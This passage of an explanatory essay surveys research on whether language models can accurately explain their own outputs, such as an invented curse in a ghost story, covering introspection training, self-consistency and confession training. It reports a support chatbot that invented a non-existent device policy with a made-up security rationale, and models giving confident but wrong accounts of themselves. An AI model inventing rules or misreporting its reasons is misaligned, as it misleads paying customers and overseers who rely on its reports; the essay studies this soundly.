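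Smaller details are even harder. Karvonen and colleagues mention that a minor edit to the prompt might change the main character of a generated story from Sarah to Anna. They tried to keep such cases out of their main tests because they didn't expect that anyone could predict them from what people can currently say about a model. If the model names the sextant's maker Silas Penhallow, perhaps nobody can yet put the reason into words.

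### Do explanations help anyone predict?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also describes a way to test whether a model's explanations are informative in general. A predictor, usually another model, sees how the first model answered one question and guesses how it will answer a changed version. The predictor then guesses again after reading the first model's explanation. If the explanation improves the guess, it contains useful information. In the sextant example, the predictor would guess whether the model would still include the curse if "for a ghost story" were removed.

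The results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from all its main models improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the guesses that would otherwise have been wrong. Karvonen and colleagues tested two models and found no such benefit before giving them special training. They think the tasks may account for the difference. The first study had models explain how they classified rows of structured data, while theirs had models explain odd answers to open-ended requests. Inventing a curse is more like answering an open-ended request, so their result is more relevant here.

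### Writing the backstory first

The user can avoid some of these difficulties by having the model write the sextant's history before it describes the sextant. The reason in the story then exists before she asks for it. A written note also made models much better at keeping to a secret word in Hangman.

Suppose the model writes in a file that a man in Whitby made the sextant in 1790, that he drowned while testing it, and that his widow then cursed it. The user agrees not to open the file until the end, and the model offers her the sextant. When she asks why it is cursed, the model's answer can be right or wrong. "The maker's widow cursed it" agrees with the file, and "A jilted navigator cursed it" doesn't. Without the file, either answer would only have added to the story. The file is safer than the model's private notes because the user can read it afterwards and some services delete private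 notes between turns.

Writing the history first also means that the drowning could have caused the curse. In the original conversation, the drowning came too late to have produced the word "cursed". To test whether the history matters, an experimenter could edit the file so that the maker died old and contented and his widow sold the sextant without a word, then have the model describe the sextant 50 times. If the curses disappear, the history was a cause of the output as well as the reason in the story. If they remain, the model would probably have added a curse regardless of the history.

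But the file doesn't show why the model chose a drowning and a vengeful widow, and the model is no better able to explain that choice than it was to explain the curse. Having the model write its reasons in the file as well doesn't help much. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their system on a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning sometimes left out important parts of the decision. The model can settle how the maker died by writing it down, because the maker is invented, but writing down a reason for choosing that death doesn't make it the real reason. An experimenter could, however, edit the written reason and see whether the story changes.

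### Training models to report on themselves

This testing takes dozens of samples, so a reliable first explanation from the model would be convenient. Several groups have tried to train models to give better reports, but those reports cover quite different things.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between two washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had five random weights, one for each attribute, and the researchers trained the model to make the choices those weights implied, without ever telling it the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute. It couldn't get the answer from common sense, because the weights were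 random, or from its earlier choices, because they weren't in the conversation.

The model learned to choose well long before it learned to describe how it was choosing. At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. At a checkpoint three times as far into training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models in the same family eventually chose about as well but never reported accurately. For two of them, the reported weights correlated negatively with those their choices implied.

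A report can be accurate without being grounded, so the researchers also examined the models' weights. They made 32 pairs of models, training each pair on one new character. In each pair, one model was built on the early version and reported badly, and the other was built on the late version and reported well. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the good reporters and 0.08 for the bad ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that the good reporters used some of the same parts of the weights for both tasks.

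But the two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues say that their method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. They suggest that a good reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", like the hospital patient who says he had porridge and happens to be right. The models' reports also concern standing preferences that show up across many choices. A model with this ability might be able to report that it favours disasters at sea, which would be useful background but wouldn't explain to the user why this sextant got a curse.

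A smaller result in *Me, Myself, and π* suggests the same thing. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with arbitrary words, and it became better at saying what its first word would be, although they hadn't trained it on that question. This may mean little for first words, because a model that has learned to begin with "maple" may also begin with "maple" when someone asks what its first word will be.

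In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the question behind the prompt test, which is whether the answer would change if part of the request were missing. They used three settings. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a suggested answer, judged people's conduct in Reddit posts, which its instructions framed in the first or third person, and decided whether to refuse requests from users who claimed various roles. The researchers ran the original model with and without each cue to find the correct explanations, then trained it to give them.

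This training also changed the model's behaviour slightly, so some of the training explanations no longer matched it. In those cases, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in the three settings, whereas a model that had only memorised the training explanations would have kept describing its original behaviour. The result depended on a penalty that limited how far the behaviour drifted. Without it, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. With the penalty, the effect held even when all the training explanations came from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, although the explanations' accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

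Guo and colleagues also copied hidden states from one multiple-choice prompt to another. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the explanations are at least partly grounded. But each model learned about only one kind of cue, which somebody else always named. With similar training on stories, a model might be able to say whether it would still have added a curse without the words "ghost story", but that wouldn't enable it to point out a cause the user hadn't thought of.

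Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of cues, using tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about edits to prompts, most of them from real users. Before training, the models failed at one version of this task. When asked whether their verdict on a Reddit post would change if the user hadn't given an opinion, Qwen3-8B always said yes and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations, on new cases similar to the training data.

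They found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own workings. A second model trained on the same facts about the first predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did. Guo and colleagues regard their result as a kind of privileged access, but it mainly compares a model's explanations with the outdated ones the model had learned from. Outperforming another model with the same training is a harder test. This disagreement doesn't matter to a user who only wants a correct prediction.

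Training models to answer open-ended questions like the user's worked less well. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did better without them.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that all these efforts share the goal of *self-consistency*, by which they mean that a model's descriptions of its behaviour should agree with what it does. The paper argues for a research programme and reports no new experiments. In the simplest version, a description scores 0 if it agrees with the model's behaviour and −1 if it doesn't, and training tries to raise the average score. The description may be a comparison, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one", or a general claim, such as "I am honest". It may also concern the model's internal mechanisms, its confidence, or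 the effects of its training.

Developers can make a model's description agree with its behaviour by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour. Suppose a model writes that it gives objects curses only in ghost stories, but it also does so in love stories. Training could make the claim true by stopping the curses in love stories. The claim would be reliable from then on, but it wouldn't explain any curse the model had already written. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model might pass a consistency test by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. For example, "I chose something that suited your request" would be consistent with almost anything the model did.

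OpenAI's work on confessions has a narrower aim. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the work, reporting that OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded the confession's honesty independently of how well the model had done the task. Admitting a fault therefore needn't reduce the model's reward for the answer. The summary also reports that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Such a confession could be useful if the model had added a curse after the user asked for none, or had denied following a developer's hidden instruction to add one. But a curse in a ghost story isn't normally misbehaviour, so the model would have nothing to confess.

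### A policy that didn't exist

A model can also invent something, and a reason for it, when nobody has asked for fiction. In April 2025, programmers using the code editor Cursor found that switching computers logged them out. When one of them wrote to the company's support address, a reply signed "Sam" said that each subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. Sam was a chatbot, and Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions before Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised. Ars Technica reported that he traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure, which had gone wrong for some users.

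The bot invented a rule and then gave a reason that suited it, much as the model had done with the sextant. Security is a sensible reason to limit devices, just as a drowned maker is a sensible origin for a sextant's curse. In the ghost story, a suitable explanation is enough because the user knows the sextant is invented.

Cursor's rules, by contrast, already existed before the bot wrote anything, and its reply misreported them to customers who were deciding whether to keep paying. These customers weren't taking part in make-believe, and nothing in the email from "Sam" suggested that they should be. The stated purpose probably did harm of its own, because a rule is easier to believe when it seems to have a point. It may even have seemed to explain the logouts. A customer should ask where the company has published the rule before asking what it is for.

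Changing the prompt can sometimes reveal why a model makes up a fact. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues describe, a model needed a file name, didn't have one, and invented it. Its instructions included a rule to respond with "NO other text". When the investigating model removed that rule, the first model pointed out that the file was missing. A company whose support bot invents policies can also test a prompt change, such as adding an instruction that lets the bot say it doesn't know. That would be more informative than asking the bot why it had mentioned security.

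### Relying on the answers

A user who wants to know what happened in the story can continue it with "its maker drowned", as long as that fits what the model has already written. Testing the model wouldn't make this a better answer for the story. The answer doesn't show that the model had planned the drowning before she asked. If she is thinking of buying a real sextant, a chatbot's story about its maker can't replace the dealer's records.

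"Because you wanted a ghost story" is useful as writing advice, which she can judge for herself. It is also a guess about the model, and worth testing. If she is tired of curses and plans to avoid them by never mentioning ghosts, she should first try the request with and without the mention of ghosts. Ten runs of each would usually be enough to reveal a difference as large as 92% versus 18%.

She can rely on the model's description of what caused its output only as far as she can check it. If the stated cause is certain words in her request, she can remove them and see whether the output changes. She can't run this test if the stated cause is a thought about shipwrecks or an idea from a Victorian sea story, so she shouldn't base a decision on that answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for tracing what a model does back to its training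 data, but these aren't available in an ordinary chat window.
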